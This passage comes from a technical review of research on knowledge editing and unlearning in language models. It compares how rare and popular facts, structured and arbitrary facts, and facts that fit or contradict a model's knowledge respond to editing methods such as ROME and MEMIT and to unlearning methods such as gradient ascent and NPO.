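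Answer length also complicates the comparison. *AnyEdit* (2025) found that MEMIT and the related method AlphaEdit performed much worse when the new answer was longer than 30 tokens. Birthdays and most names are far shorter than that, so this effect can't explain a difference between birthdays and sports. It could affect a comparison between sports and the most open-ended facts, such as descriptions of someone's work, because their answers are usually longer as well as more varied.

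## Are facts about rare entities harder to edit than facts about famous ones?

Merullo and colleagues suspected that frequency explained why their model lost facts about chief executives but kept facts about largest cities. The evidence from edits to single facts is more mixed. Edits to rare facts work about as well as edits to common ones. When the question is reworded, edits that add a true fact work slightly less well for rare facts, while edits that replace a true fact with a false one work less well for famous facts. Among the facts an edit wasn't meant to change, those with well-connected answers seem to break most often.

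Facts that seldom appear in training data are usually called long-tail knowledge. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition of the term, which explains some of the confusion about "rare" facts. They explain that models learn such facts poorly because training, on average, adjusts the weights towards a fact in proportion to how often it appears, and updates from more common material often overwrite those adjustments. This doesn't settle how rare facts respond to editing, because a weakly learned fact gives an edit little to build on but also little to overcome.

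### Adding true medical facts

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, took facts from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms. For each fact, they counted the biomedical abstracts in PubMed that mention both the subject and the object. They then edited the facts into language models and compared four groups, ranging from facts with fewer than 10 such abstracts to facts with at least 1,000. The table gives the scores for the rarest and most common groups.

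| Method | Reliability (rarest, commonest) | Generalisation (rarest, commonest) | Locality (rarest, commonest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0%, 98.7% | 68.4%, 72.5% | 83.7%, 84.5% |
| MEMIT | 86.2%, 89.9% | 47.4%, 50.0% | 98.1%, 97.4% |
| MEND | 91.3%, 91.0% | 46.8%, 49.9% | 89.6%, 90.9% |
| IKE | 83.9%, 85.9% | 43.7%, 48.8% | 97.8%, 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 32.5%, 34.8% | 40.4%, 44.6% | 96.8%, 97.6% |

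MEND trains a second network to turn an example of the new fact into a change to the weights. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples and leaves the weights unchanged.

Rarity has almost no effect on whether a ROME edit succeeds, as expected, because ROME hits its target value exactly however rarely the subject appears in text. MEMIT only approximates the target, and its reliability is 3.7 percentage points lower for the rarest facts.

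Every method generalises less well for the rarest facts than for the most common ones, by 3 to 5 points. The most common group has only 210 test facts, so its ROME score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. But the next group, with 1,103 facts, also scored 72.5%, so the difference is probably real. The gap is largest for IKE, which doesn't change the model's weights, so the way edits are stored can't fully explain the difficulty with rare facts. A model may be worse at recognising two wordings of the same question when it knows little about the subject.

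Locality is about the same in all four groups, so by this measure, changing a rare fact does no more damage to unrelated answers than changing a common one.

The size of the rarity gap depends heavily on the question used to measure it. The researchers made each edit with an unfinished statement ("The finding site of X is") and tested generalisation with a reworded question ("Where is X typically found?"). They also asked a plain question ("What is the finding site of X?") before and after the edit. On the plain question, the biomedical model BioMedLM was 22.9% less accurate on the rarest facts than on the most common ones before editing, and still 16.2% less accurate after editing with ROME. These are relative differences. The corresponding gap in ROME's generalisation scores is only about 6%.

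The gap between common and rare facts existed before editing, and ROME narrowed it. Because the edits add true facts, the model's score after editing also includes facts it already knew, and it knew more of the common ones. A fairer test of editing would use only facts that the model got wrong beforehand.

### How much do one-to-many relations explain?

Yi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to one-to-many relations, in which a subject has several correct objects. These relations account for 90.4% of the rarest facts, and the share falls as facts become more common. Before editing, the models' accuracy on one-to-one facts hardly changed with frequency, but their accuracy on one-to-many facts rose steadily. Editing improved accuracy on one-to-many facts, but it remained lower than on one-to-one facts. Among the rarest facts, BioMedLM was 42.2% more accurate on one-to-one facts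 than on one-to-many facts before editing, and 16.4% more accurate after editing with ROME.

These figures allow a rough check on how much of the rarity effect comes from the mix of relations. Let $a$ be the accuracy on one-to-many facts, $r$ the ratio by which one-to-one facts do better, and $m$ the share of one-to-many facts in a group. The average accuracy of the group is then

$$a\,\big[m + r(1-m)\big]$$

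After ROME, $r = 1.164$ if the 16.4% is a relative difference, as the paper's other comparisons are. With $m = 0.904$, the rarest group averages $1.016a$. If the most common group contained no one-to-many facts, it would average $1.164a$, and the rarest group would be about 13% lower. The mix of relations therefore explains at most about four-fifths of the 16.2% gap measured after editing. The true share is smaller because the most common group does contain some one-to-many facts.

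Before editing, the mix could have explained the whole gap only if about 83% of the most common facts were one-to-one. So something else about rare facts matters after the edit, though the calculation doesn't show what. Frequency itself may have an effect. The dataset's 21 relations may also appear in different proportions in each group and differ in how many possible answers they have.

Part of the penalty on one-to-many facts comes from the scoring. Hypertension is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. If the answer key lists only heart disease, a model that has learned all three and names one at random will be marked correct a third of the time, even though all three answers are true. After an edit, a model that answers "stroke" is likewise marked wrong. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) treats a new fact in a one-to-many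 relation as an addition to a set of objects, but ROME can only promote one object over the rest.

Yi and colleagues split the plain-question results, but not the generalisation scores, by type of relation, so their results don't show how much of the 4-point gap in ROME's generalisation would remain among one-to-one facts. The gap among those facts would be the relevant figure for birthdays. A stranger's birthday is a very rare fact, but it has one correct answer, so the main difficulty in the medical data doesn't apply to it.

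### Overwriting facts about famous subjects

An earlier study suggests the opposite. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) edited CounterFact facts one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and sorted the results by popularity. They measured popularity in three ways: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths in Wikidata between the subject and the original object.

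On the prompts used for editing, success stayed high at every level of popularity, with only a gentle decline. On reworded prompts it fell much further for popular facts:

| Measure of popularity | ROME, drop below its average | MEMIT, drop below its average |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | About 14 points | About 11 points |
| Links of the subject | About 21 points | About 13 points |
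| Paths between subject and object | About 9 points | About 7 points |

ROME's average on reworded prompts was 74.7% and MEMIT's was 78.2%, so these are large drops.

They also found that the standard benchmarks mostly contain obscure facts. Typical subjects in CounterFact and ZsRE get 100 to 1,000 page views a month, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 in two widely used sets of quiz and search questions. Llama 2 often failed to recall the facts it was supposed to unlearn. Before any edit, it completed 31.8% of the CounterFact prompts with the true answer, or 57.0% when the prompt included instructions and examples. For about one fact in six, it assigned the true object no higher probability than the false one. Editing such a fact overwrites very little, so the benchmark averages probably overstate how well these methods would work on facts that people ask about.

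Another experiment suggests why fame might matter. When Ma and colleagues put part of the subject's Wikipedia article before the prompt, with the original answer removed, ROME's success rate fell from 99.9% to 55.7%, and the old answer came back 26.3% of the time. MEMIT's success rate was higher, at 81.2%. Text about the subject seems to bring back the old answer even when the answer isn't in it. A model has learned many more related facts about a famous subject, and a reworded question may bring up some of them, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

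The popularity comparison also combines facts from different relations. In CounterFact, the answer for "is a member of" is always FIFA, while the model rarely gives the correct answer when asked which cities are twinned. If famous subjects appear more often in some relations than in others, differences between relations could explain part of the drop.

### Why the two results can both be right

Frequency would help the medical edits, which insert true facts, because the training data already supports the new answer for common pairs. It would hinder the CounterFact edits, which insert false facts, because the training data supports the old answer for popular facts.

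*LMEnt* (2025) describes a set of models trained only on Wikipedia, with an index of every passage that mentions each entity, including by nickname or pronoun. Researchers can use the index to count how often a subject and an object appeared together in training. That count predicted the models' recall better than page views did, which is a reason for caution about studies that use page views as a stand-in for it.

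In the editing experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model was given a false fact and then had to complete the same statement, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The edit counted as successful if the model answered "Rome". Edits succeeded most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together. Early in training, between 58% and 78% of edits succeeded. After about one pass through the data, the model's strongest associations had become hard to edit.

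The second kind of support gave a less expected result. The model accepted the false answer more readily when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject, so familiarity with the new object doesn't fully explain how readily the model accepts an edit. A model that has often seen France and Rome together has presumably learned some other connection between them, which may interfere with the edit. In the medical data, by contrast, the pairs that often appear together do have the relation that the edit asserts.

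The *LMEnt* edits change the prompt and not the weights, so they show how firmly a model holds to an answer, not how well ROME can rewrite it. Still, together with the CounterFact results, they suggest that obscure arbitrary facts are among the easiest to overwrite. A false birthday for a stranger meets almost no resistance, whereas a false birthday for Einstein has to compete with every biography in the training data. (Whether frequency also makes a fact harder to remove is a separate question.)

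### Which known facts break when another changes?

The results so far concern whether the edited fact itself is rare or famous. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied the facts around it instead. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, drawn from 39 relations and checked against Wikidata. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. The graph leaves out one-to-many relations, so a changed answer is much less likely to also be correct.

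For each update, they chose a fact and trained the model to give a false answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights, with 150 question-and-answer pairs about the new fact and 500 about other things. Then they tested other facts at distances of one to five steps. If $C_d$ is the number of facts at distance $d$ that the model answered correctly before the update, and $F_d$ is the number of those that it then got wrong, the flip rate is

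$$\mathrm{FR}_d = \frac{F_d}{C_d}$$

A model is more likely to be wrong about rare facts even before an update. Counting only the facts it already knew separates these errors from damage caused by the update.

Across four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, between 21% and 52% of the known facts flipped. The damage decreased only modestly with distance from the update. In one set of runs on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the model's answers became wrong for 94% of known facts one step away and 75% of those five steps away. A fact five steps away usually has little to do with the update, so this looks more like widespread damage than an error spreading between neighbouring facts. Zhang and colleagues checked for a general collapse with 50 unrelated questions, too few to measure a milder decline precisely.

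A fact counts as popular here if many facts in the graph share its answer. In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than rare ones, whether the updated fact was itself popular or rare. Similar names explain little of this, because pairs of entities with nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the total, though their flip rate was 64%.

The evidence on which updates do the most harm is weaker. Updates to popular facts generally caused more errors than updates to rare facts, most clearly in the 9-billion-parameter model, but results in the other models were much noisier. Popular updates also shifted the model's attention to the entity in the question more than rare updates did, but only for the nearest neighbours. A later experiment with ten updates of each kind and no protective measures gave the opposite order, with rare updates flipping 85.1% of known facts and popular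 updates 80.5%. Excluding the nearest neighbours, of which rare facts have few, does not change that order. Ten updates are too few to settle the matter, but the paper's title overstates the evidence on this point.

The researchers also tried to prevent the damage by penalising the model, during each update, for changing its answers to a small set of other questions. Protecting popular facts lowered the average flip rate from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 71.6% for rare facts and 74.7% for randomly chosen ones. Rare facts did better than random ones, although they should have done worst if popularity were the whole explanation. On batches of CounterFact updates, popular facts again worked best, while rare facts did better than random ones in one model and worse in the other.

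### Popular answers or small answer sets?

Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular when many other facts share its answer, even if its subject is obscure. The country of a little-known American town is a popular fact, for example, because its answer is "United States". The study therefore provides little evidence about whether facts about famous people or places are fragile.

The measure also tends to rise when a relation has few possible answers. A relation with $S$ subjects spread evenly over $N$ answers gives each answer $S/N$ links. With 1,500 athletes, each of three sports would get 500 links, and each of 365 birthdays about four. By this measure, an athlete's sport is a very popular fact and the same athlete's birthday is a rare one, even if every fact appears equally often in the training text. The five updates in one of the paper's checks all came from two relations with few possible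 answers, the country of a city and the country where a company is incorporated.

Popular facts may therefore flip more often because more of them belong to relations with few possible answers. That would count against the idea that open-ended facts are more fragile, especially since lucky guesses lower the flip rate when there are few answers.

But lucky guesses before the update have the opposite effect. Suppose a model knows nothing about a list of towns and answers "United States" every time. It will be right about the American towns, so the test will count those facts as known. An update that shifts the model's default country would then make all those answers wrong, although the model lost no knowledge of any town. Few birthdays could pass the first test this way. Comparing common and rare answers within one relation would hold the number of possible answers fixed. To deal with lucky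 guesses as well, one could keep only the facts that the model gets right with high confidence or in several wordings.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They say that their measure captures how connected the answer is, not how often the complete fact appears, and that the frequency of the relation may contribute to the result. They add that separating these causes would take comparisons that control for the relation. The measure correlates only modestly with outside signs of popularity, at 0.41 with how often an entity's name appears in a sample of Wikipedia and 0.26 with page views. They also caution that LoRA updates with fixed settings may not represent other methods. A ROME edit changes one matrix once, so there is no particular reason to expect it to break half of a model's other facts.

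### Do newly learned rare facts last?

Zhang and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier evidence that newly learned long-tail facts are especially hard to keep. In the work they cite, *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Chen, Geng and colleagues trained models on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until the models had learned them perfectly. They then trained the models on something else and tested them on the original facts again.

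They used three kinds of facts. The first kind pairs random eight-character strings, such as the key "e6395973" with another string. The second comes from PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure entities, and the third from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

| Facts learned first | Still correct after training on other facts (Llama 3 8B) | Still correct after training on code, maths or chat (Llama 3 8B) | Still correct after training on other facts (Mistral 7B) |
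|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 13.5% | 38.9% | 15.0% |
| PopQA | 47.0% | 58.4% | 82.9% |
| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 57.9% | 83.2% |

Chen and colleagues' results give no sign that models forget rare facts about real entities faster. Llama retained facts about the obscure entities in PopQA slightly better than answers to the quiz questions, and Mistral retained both equally well. They conclude that long-tail data is the hardest to retain, but that conclusion depends on the results for random strings.

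The results for the random strings are more about the difference between arbitrary and structured facts than about rarity. Each string is completely arbitrary and contains about 41 bits if every character is one of 36 letters and digits, nearly five times as much as a birthday. All three sets had 2,000 facts, none known beforehand, so prior frequency is unlikely to explain why the results differed. But the strings are also unlike ordinary text, and the models made a fixed 20 passes over them, whereas training on the other sets continued until the error was almost zero.

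The later training data affected retention at least as much as the type of fact did. In Llama, training on the LAMA questions cut retention of PopQA facts to 7.7%, while training on web questions left it at 72.5%. Mixing random words into the earlier training and ordinary text into the later training raised retention to 53.2% for the strings and to more than 84% for the other two sets.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (July 2026) confirmed how much later training matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, one after another. After 20 facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones in runs that repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46% in runs that used 24 varied examples of each.

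To find out which half of the process was responsible, they varied the training for an original fact and for the ten facts that followed it separately:

| Original fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

In the experiment with invented facts, only the training of the later facts clearly affected how durable the original fact was. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edited facts survive later training less well than facts from the original training, and suggests two reasons. The first is that the original training expressed each fact in many ways. The experiment is some evidence against this, since varied wording made the original fact no more durable, although 24 examples are far fewer than a well-known fact gets in ordinary training. The second reason, that an edit sits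 in one or a few layers while older knowledge is spread over many, remains open.

Later training also undoes some edits made with the standard methods. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025), a Llama 2 model with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits gave the new answer 93.2% of the time before further training and 50.5% of the time after LoRA training on unrelated reasoning questions. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the erased edits tended to involve less frequent terms. This is the most direct hint that edits to rare facts are lost sooner, but it comes from looking at examples, not from a controlled comparison.

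A model may retain a fact that it no longer gives in its answers. O'Neill and colleagues studied cases where a model trained on repeated statements had come to fail every question about an earlier fact. They measured the log-probability the model assigned to a plain statement of that fact. In the median case, 69% of the increase from learning the fact remained.

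## Are common facts harder to unlearn than rare ones?

Common facts are usually harder to unlearn than rare ones. After the same unlearning, models tend to keep more of the facts they saw most often in training, especially when tested on a fact in a different form from the one used to unlearn it. There are exceptions, and the cause is still unclear. There is much less evidence that structured facts are harder to remove because of their structure and not just because they are common.

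### Biographies shown ten times as often

The main evidence comes from *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025). It trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. Each biography gives a person's birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The biographies of a sixth of the people, the frequent group, appeared ten times as often as everyone else's. Another sixth made up the rare group.

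The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people, none of them from these two groups. This taught the models to answer questions about facts that appeared only in biographies. By the end of training, their ROUGE-L scores were about 99% for completing biographies and about 80% for answering questions about people who had no questions in the training data. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, in the same order.

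The researchers then made the models unlearn one attribute for either the frequent or the rare group. They trained only on the questions but tested on both the questions and the biographies. When they used gradient ascent to remove employers from the smallest model, its score on the questions fell below 20% for both groups, at a similar rate. But when the model had to complete a biography instead, it kept about 20 points more of its accuracy on the frequent group than on the rare one.

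Much of the damage was to question answering in general. For people the researchers had not tried to make the model forget, the score dropped by 25% on questions but only 10% on biographies.

SimNPO gave the same pattern as gradient ascent. Training on "I don't know" did not, because it removed so little that frequency could make no difference. The models still scored at least 98% on the biographies of both groups. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to the models never having seen the phrase before and simply memorising it as a response.

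The gap between the groups persisted at every model size. Larger models also kept more of the biographies while their scores on the questions fell, so unlearning looked more successful than it was. But even the largest of these models is tiny, so the trend might not continue at larger sizes.

The rare group's facts were rare only relative to the frequent group's. The models made 100 passes through the data, so even these biographies appeared at least 100 times in training. The frequent group also had more varied wording, because the researchers made its extra copies by putting the same facts into new sentences, whereas each person in the rare group apparently had a single biography. Since the test also used freshly chosen wordings, the frequent group's advantage could come from variety as much as from repetition.

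The number of possible answers seems to have mattered little. Krishnan and colleagues report very similar results across four attributes, even though employer has at most 500 possible answers and birth city has many thousands. However, they didn't set out to compare attributes, and ROUGE-L gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

### Capitals, authors and mixed facts

Krishnan and colleagues tested real facts using OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often each subject and its answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other, and sorted the facts into three groups by this count. They unlearned up to 100 facts from either the top or bottom group and used the middle group as the retain set.

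| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Mixed facts from ZsRE | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

"Rare" is also relative to the kind of fact. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, appear together 44,341 times. That puts them in the rare group of capitals, but it is twice the median for the common group of books.

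The researchers scored the model's generated answers to reworded questions. They also showed it questions with the correct answers and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". For the same loss of other abilities, scores for generated answers fell more for rare facts than for common ones. Even when the model stopped generating the correct answers for common facts, it still scored at least 99% on the true-or-false test. A model can therefore fail to name the capital of China but still accept that it is Beijing.

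The right response in the true-or-false test is always "True", so a model biased towards "True" would do well on it. This bias can't explain the whole result, since the scores for rare facts did fall, but mixing in false answers would have made the test more convincing.

For capitals and mixed facts, rare facts were easier to remove on both tests with all three methods, including training on "I don't know". The "I don't know" result fits the explanation for the exception in the small models, since OLMo has presumably seen that phrase many times. Results for books varied by method. According to the plot captions, there was a difference between common and rare facts only in generated answers for gradient ascent, only in probabilities for "I don't know" training, and in neither for SimNPO. Books also had the smallest ratio between the common and rare groups.

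The measured side effects also depended on the kind of test. Unlearning made the model worse at generating answers to unrelated questions, but it hardly affected scores on benchmarks that compare the probabilities of given answers. The researchers also had trouble choosing settings for OLMo, because the model collapsed more often than it forgot the target facts.

### Did later experiments find the same thing?

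Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues published a partial replication on Llama 3.1 8B in *Anatomy of Unlearning* (July 2026). They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia links to a fact's subject and object, and removed the most or least popular 5% of a set of facts about cities. They did this with the original model and with a copy first fine-tuned on 28,600 facts, including the ones to be removed. The table gives the ranges for gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct.

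| Model | Facts removed | Accuracy lost on those facts | Accuracy lost on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rare | 22–23 points | 9–17 points |
| Original | Popular | 10–12 points | 2–9 points |
| Fine-tuned | Rare | 20–27 points | 1–3 points |
| Fine-tuned | Popular | 59–61 points | 18–31 points |

The original model shows the same pattern as OLMo. Its ROUGE-L score on popular facts rose from 77% to about 92% after unlearning, and the researchers conclude that unlearning had strengthened the facts. But the judge found fewer correct answers after unlearning, so the higher overlap may reflect a change in the model's phrasing.

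The fine-tuned model shows the opposite pattern. It lost more than twice as much accuracy on popular facts as on rare ones, though its performance on everything else also fell sharply. Borisiuk and colleagues report that popular facts were still harder to unlearn at lower learning rates, where each training step changes the weights less. The effect of popularity therefore depends on how strongly training changes the weights, and a comparison at one setting can find either popular or rare facts harder to unlearn. In checks on Gemma 7B, rare facts were again easier to unlearn.

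Fine-tuning makes a difference because it gives the model a second, more recent source for the fact. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026) found that models that handle both images and text forgot knowledge from their original training more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning. It offers a simple proof of why the two differ. If a model learned something only in fine-tuning, restoring the earlier weights removes it without affecting what the model knew before, but there are no earlier weights to restore for a fact from the original training.

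*ShadowBench* (November 2026) found a less consistent pattern when it tested what Qwen3-8B still associated with an entity after a version of NPO had suppressed direct recall. In technology, accuracy was 65% for famous entities and 90% for obscure ones, and in entertainment it was 37% and 63%. In sports, accuracy was higher for famous entities, at 79% compared with 60% for obscure ones. The comparison covers only a few representative entities, and other differences between them could easily matter more than fame.

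None of these later tests used a language model much larger than OLMo-7B, so they don't show whether the effect holds in the largest models.

### Commonsense relations and encyclopedic facts

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, March 2026) is a benchmark that compares two kinds of knowledge instead of common and rare facts. It takes encyclopedic facts from Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's citizenship, and everyday knowledge from ConceptNet, such as what a thing is used for, where it is found and what it is part of. It includes only facts that the model already knew.

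In experiments on Llama 3 8B, the commonsense relations were much harder to remove. A plot shows these results without listing the scores, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Gradient ascent and NPO had little effect on the commonsense relations, and the editing methods AlphaEdit and WISE did better. A prompt telling the model that it did not know the answer suppressed nearly everything, but it also stopped the model from answering questions it should have answered.

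Dahal and colleagues conclude that commonsense knowledge is more deeply embedded in the weights. But the two sets differ in several ways at once:

- **Frequency.** The researchers did not count how often the facts appear in training data. They required each Wikidata entity to have at least 12 links to Wikipedia and similar sites, so those facts are not obscure, but text that implies a knife is for cutting is probably far more common than text naming a particular film's producer.
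- **Predictability.** A model can work out what many objects are for from what it knows about similar objects. It has much less to go on when asked who directed a film.
- **The number of correct answers.** Commonsense relations often have several. This should have made them look easier to remove, because a model that switches from "cutting" to "slicing" counts as having forgotten the original answer.
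- **The kind of word.** Wikidata answers are mostly names, while ConceptNet answers are mostly ordinary words.

The last difference may matter. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) applied a single step of gradient ascent to Mistral 7B and measured how much the prediction loss rose for each word. It rose more than twice as much for proper nouns as for common nouns (0.037 against 0.016). This gap was barely statistically significant, but it suggests that "cutting" would be harder to unlearn with gradient methods than a director's name, regardless of what the model knows about either.

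The effect of unlearning also depends on the model. Gradient ascent raised the share of missing answers to direct Wikidata questions from 7% to 24% in Llama and from 25% to 98% in Mistral 7B. A difference between kinds of fact in one model may therefore not appear in another.

*GONE* also shows that a model can stop generating answers while still assigning them high probability. The paper's method, NEDS, stopped Llama from generating any of the answers to direct Wikidata questions, but reduced their average probability only from 94% to 79%.

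### Predicting difficulty from a fact's circuit

If some facts are harder to remove than others, we should be able to find a sign of this inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) proposed one based on circuits, the sets of connections between a model's components that matter most for particular answers. To estimate how much a connection matters, they replace the activation that feeds into it and approximate how much the output would change.

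They start by finding two reference groups in the forget set. An optimisation procedure repeatedly unlearns different selections of facts and looks for those the model loses most easily and those it keeps. They extract a circuit for each group, and then compare the circuit of any other fact with both. If $s_E$ is its similarity to the easy circuit and $s_H$ its similarity to the hard one, the score is

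$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

which runs from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard). A fact with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.6$ scores 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to remove.

The researchers tested the score on the TOFU benchmark's fictional authors, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They replaced the benchmark's usual forget set with one chosen for low scores or one chosen for high scores. Average effectiveness across four unlearning methods was 57.8 on the usual set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. Unlearning the hard set also did slightly more damage to the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. The score had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02).

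Circuits for easy facts tended to use connections between early layers, and the same few connections recurred often. Circuits for hard facts tended to use more connections near the output, and their connections were more varied. The two groups overlapped a lot. For example, a connection from the input to the first MLP appeared in 72% of easy circuits and 53% of hard ones.

Finding the reference groups requires unlearning the same kind of facts several times, so the score is not quite a prediction made before any unlearning. It partly measures whether a fact resembles others already known to be difficult. It also correlates negatively (−0.27) with an earlier measure, under which a fact counts as hard if small random changes to the weights barely affect the model's probability for it. Facts that are hard by one measure therefore tend, if anything, to be slightly easier by the other. Cheng and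 colleagues say that the measures capture different things, but at most one of them can be a good general measure of difficulty.

### Why would a common fact be harder to remove?

Krishnan and colleagues suggest that a model has a stronger "belief" in facts it has seen often, which here means that it gives the right answer a higher probability. A simplified calculation shows how this could slow gradient ascent. Suppose the model chooses between the right answer and one alternative, and let $m$ be the right answer's lead in the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The probability of the right answer is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Gradient ascent lowers $\log p$, and its push on $m$ is proportional to

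$$\frac{d \log p}{dm} = 1 - p$$

The more certain the model is, the weaker the push. If $m$ falls at exactly this rate from a starting value of $m_0$, the time needed to bring the probability down to one half is

$$T = m_0 + e^{m_0} - 1$$

This comes to about 10 units of time for a fact with a probability of 90%, 103 for 99% and 1,005 for 99.9%. The optimisers used in practice rescale these pushes, so the real differences should be smaller.

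On this account, common facts should be harder to unlearn even when tested with questions close to the ones used for unlearning. They were in OLMo, but in the small model the two groups' scores on the questions fell together, and only their scores on the biographies differed. Belief could still explain that gap if unlearning the questions reduced the right answer's lead over other answers in the biographies by the same amount for every person, because the answers with the largest leads would then survive more often. Both groups began with nearly perfect scores, which would hide any difference in their leads, but comparing the answers' log-probabilities before unlearning would have revealed it.

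Another possibility is that a model stores a common fact in more places. A model that has read ten versions of a biography may have learned several partly separate ways of producing the employer's name, and training on questions might disrupt only some of them. Facts that are hard to unlearn have scattered circuits, which fits this idea. But nobody has shown that common facts have scattered circuits, and researchers can't test this with the TOFU facts because the model learned them all from the same fine-tuning data.

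A raw count also doesn't show how many sources a fact comes from. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia with a separate removable part for each article, and distinguishes facts found in several articles from those found in only one. In such a model, a fact repeated ten times in one article would be easy to remove, but a fact found in ten articles should survive removing the part for any one of them. Krishnan and colleagues' counts for OLMo would be the same in both cases.

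The remaining explanation is that related facts give the model more routes to a common answer. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) tested a version of this on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. The study used one graph linking characters who appear together in the Harry Potter books, and another linking people and things that appear together in Wikipedia articles on US senators. The study then scored each question by how many entities it named and how close those entities were to the most prominent ones.

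Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer a question correctly if the fact was well connected to others, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a method that trains the model to give generic continuations instead of the real ones, the correlation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, it was negative in every case (−0.14 to −0.25), meaning that the best-connected facts were now the most likely to be lost. The researchers suggest that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes the same weights repeatedly.

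If that is right, a fact's connections to other facts make it harder to remove with methods that override the answer but easier to remove with methods that target the weights, at least when its neighbours are being removed too. This would also help explain why Borisiuk and colleagues' fine-tuned model lost so many popular facts.

The evidence is weaker than the consistent correlations suggest, because the score measures the wording of a question, not the fact itself. When Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to name more entities, the number of correct answers changed in the direction they expected for each method, but the added names also gave the models more clues. The pattern also failed for questions that appealed to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official…"). These had the highest average scores, so gradient ascent should have left fewer correct answers to them, but the share of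 correct answers was 5 to 17 percentage points higher than for the plain questions on all four models and both subjects.

### Frequency or structure?

The invented biographies are the best evidence that frequency matters by itself. The answers were random in both groups, so neither had more structure, but the frequent facts were still harder to remove. The main reservation is that the varied wording may also have contributed to the difference.

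Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because some TOFU facts were much harder to unlearn than others even though the model had seen them about equally often in fine-tuning. But it isn't clear that structure was responsible, because the words that stood out in the questions were similar in both groups. "Genre", for instance, was near the top of both lists.

One result suggests that structured facts can be easier to remove. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) compared nine types of question before and after unlearning. When it applied NPO to Qwen3-8B, the score for questions about genre fell from 53% to 4%, while questions about birth and origin still scored 29% and those about parents and family 31%. A genre comes from a short list and is often guessable from other details, whereas a birthplace or a parent's name is close to arbitrary. However, this was the most extreme of six combinations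 of model and method, and the score counts shared words, so an answer with the wrong details may still earn some credit.

The commonsense relations in *GONE* are both more structured and probably more common than the Wikidata facts, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of frequency and structure. An experiment would have to vary them independently. The invented biographies would suit this because they mention the random employer and the predictable working city equally often. But Krishnan and colleagues left the working city out of their unlearning tests because the models had not learned it as well as the other attributes.

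## Does it matter how well the new fact fits what the model already knows?

Arbitrary facts could be easier to change than structured ones, even when they have more possible answers, because changing them contradicts less of what the model has learned. Changing a stranger's birthday from 4 March to 9 June contradicts nothing else, but saying that LeBron James plays baseball conflicts with what the model has learned about his team and league. The evidence leans toward this explanation, but most of the experiments can't separate the effect of poor fit from the effects of how surprising the new fact is or how often the old one appeared in training.

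### Calling a cat a plant

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested whether edits fail more often when the new fact conflicts with a model's categories. Calling a British Shorthair a kind of dog leaves it among the animals, while calling a cat a kind of plant does not. They named this conflict "perplexingness" and measured it by the probability that the model gave the new object $o^*$ before the edit. They measured how badly the edit failed in the same way afterwards:

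$$\text{perplexingness} = -\log P_{\text{before}}(o^* \mid s, r), \qquad \text{ineffectiveness} = -\log P_{\text{after}}(o^* \mid s, r)$$

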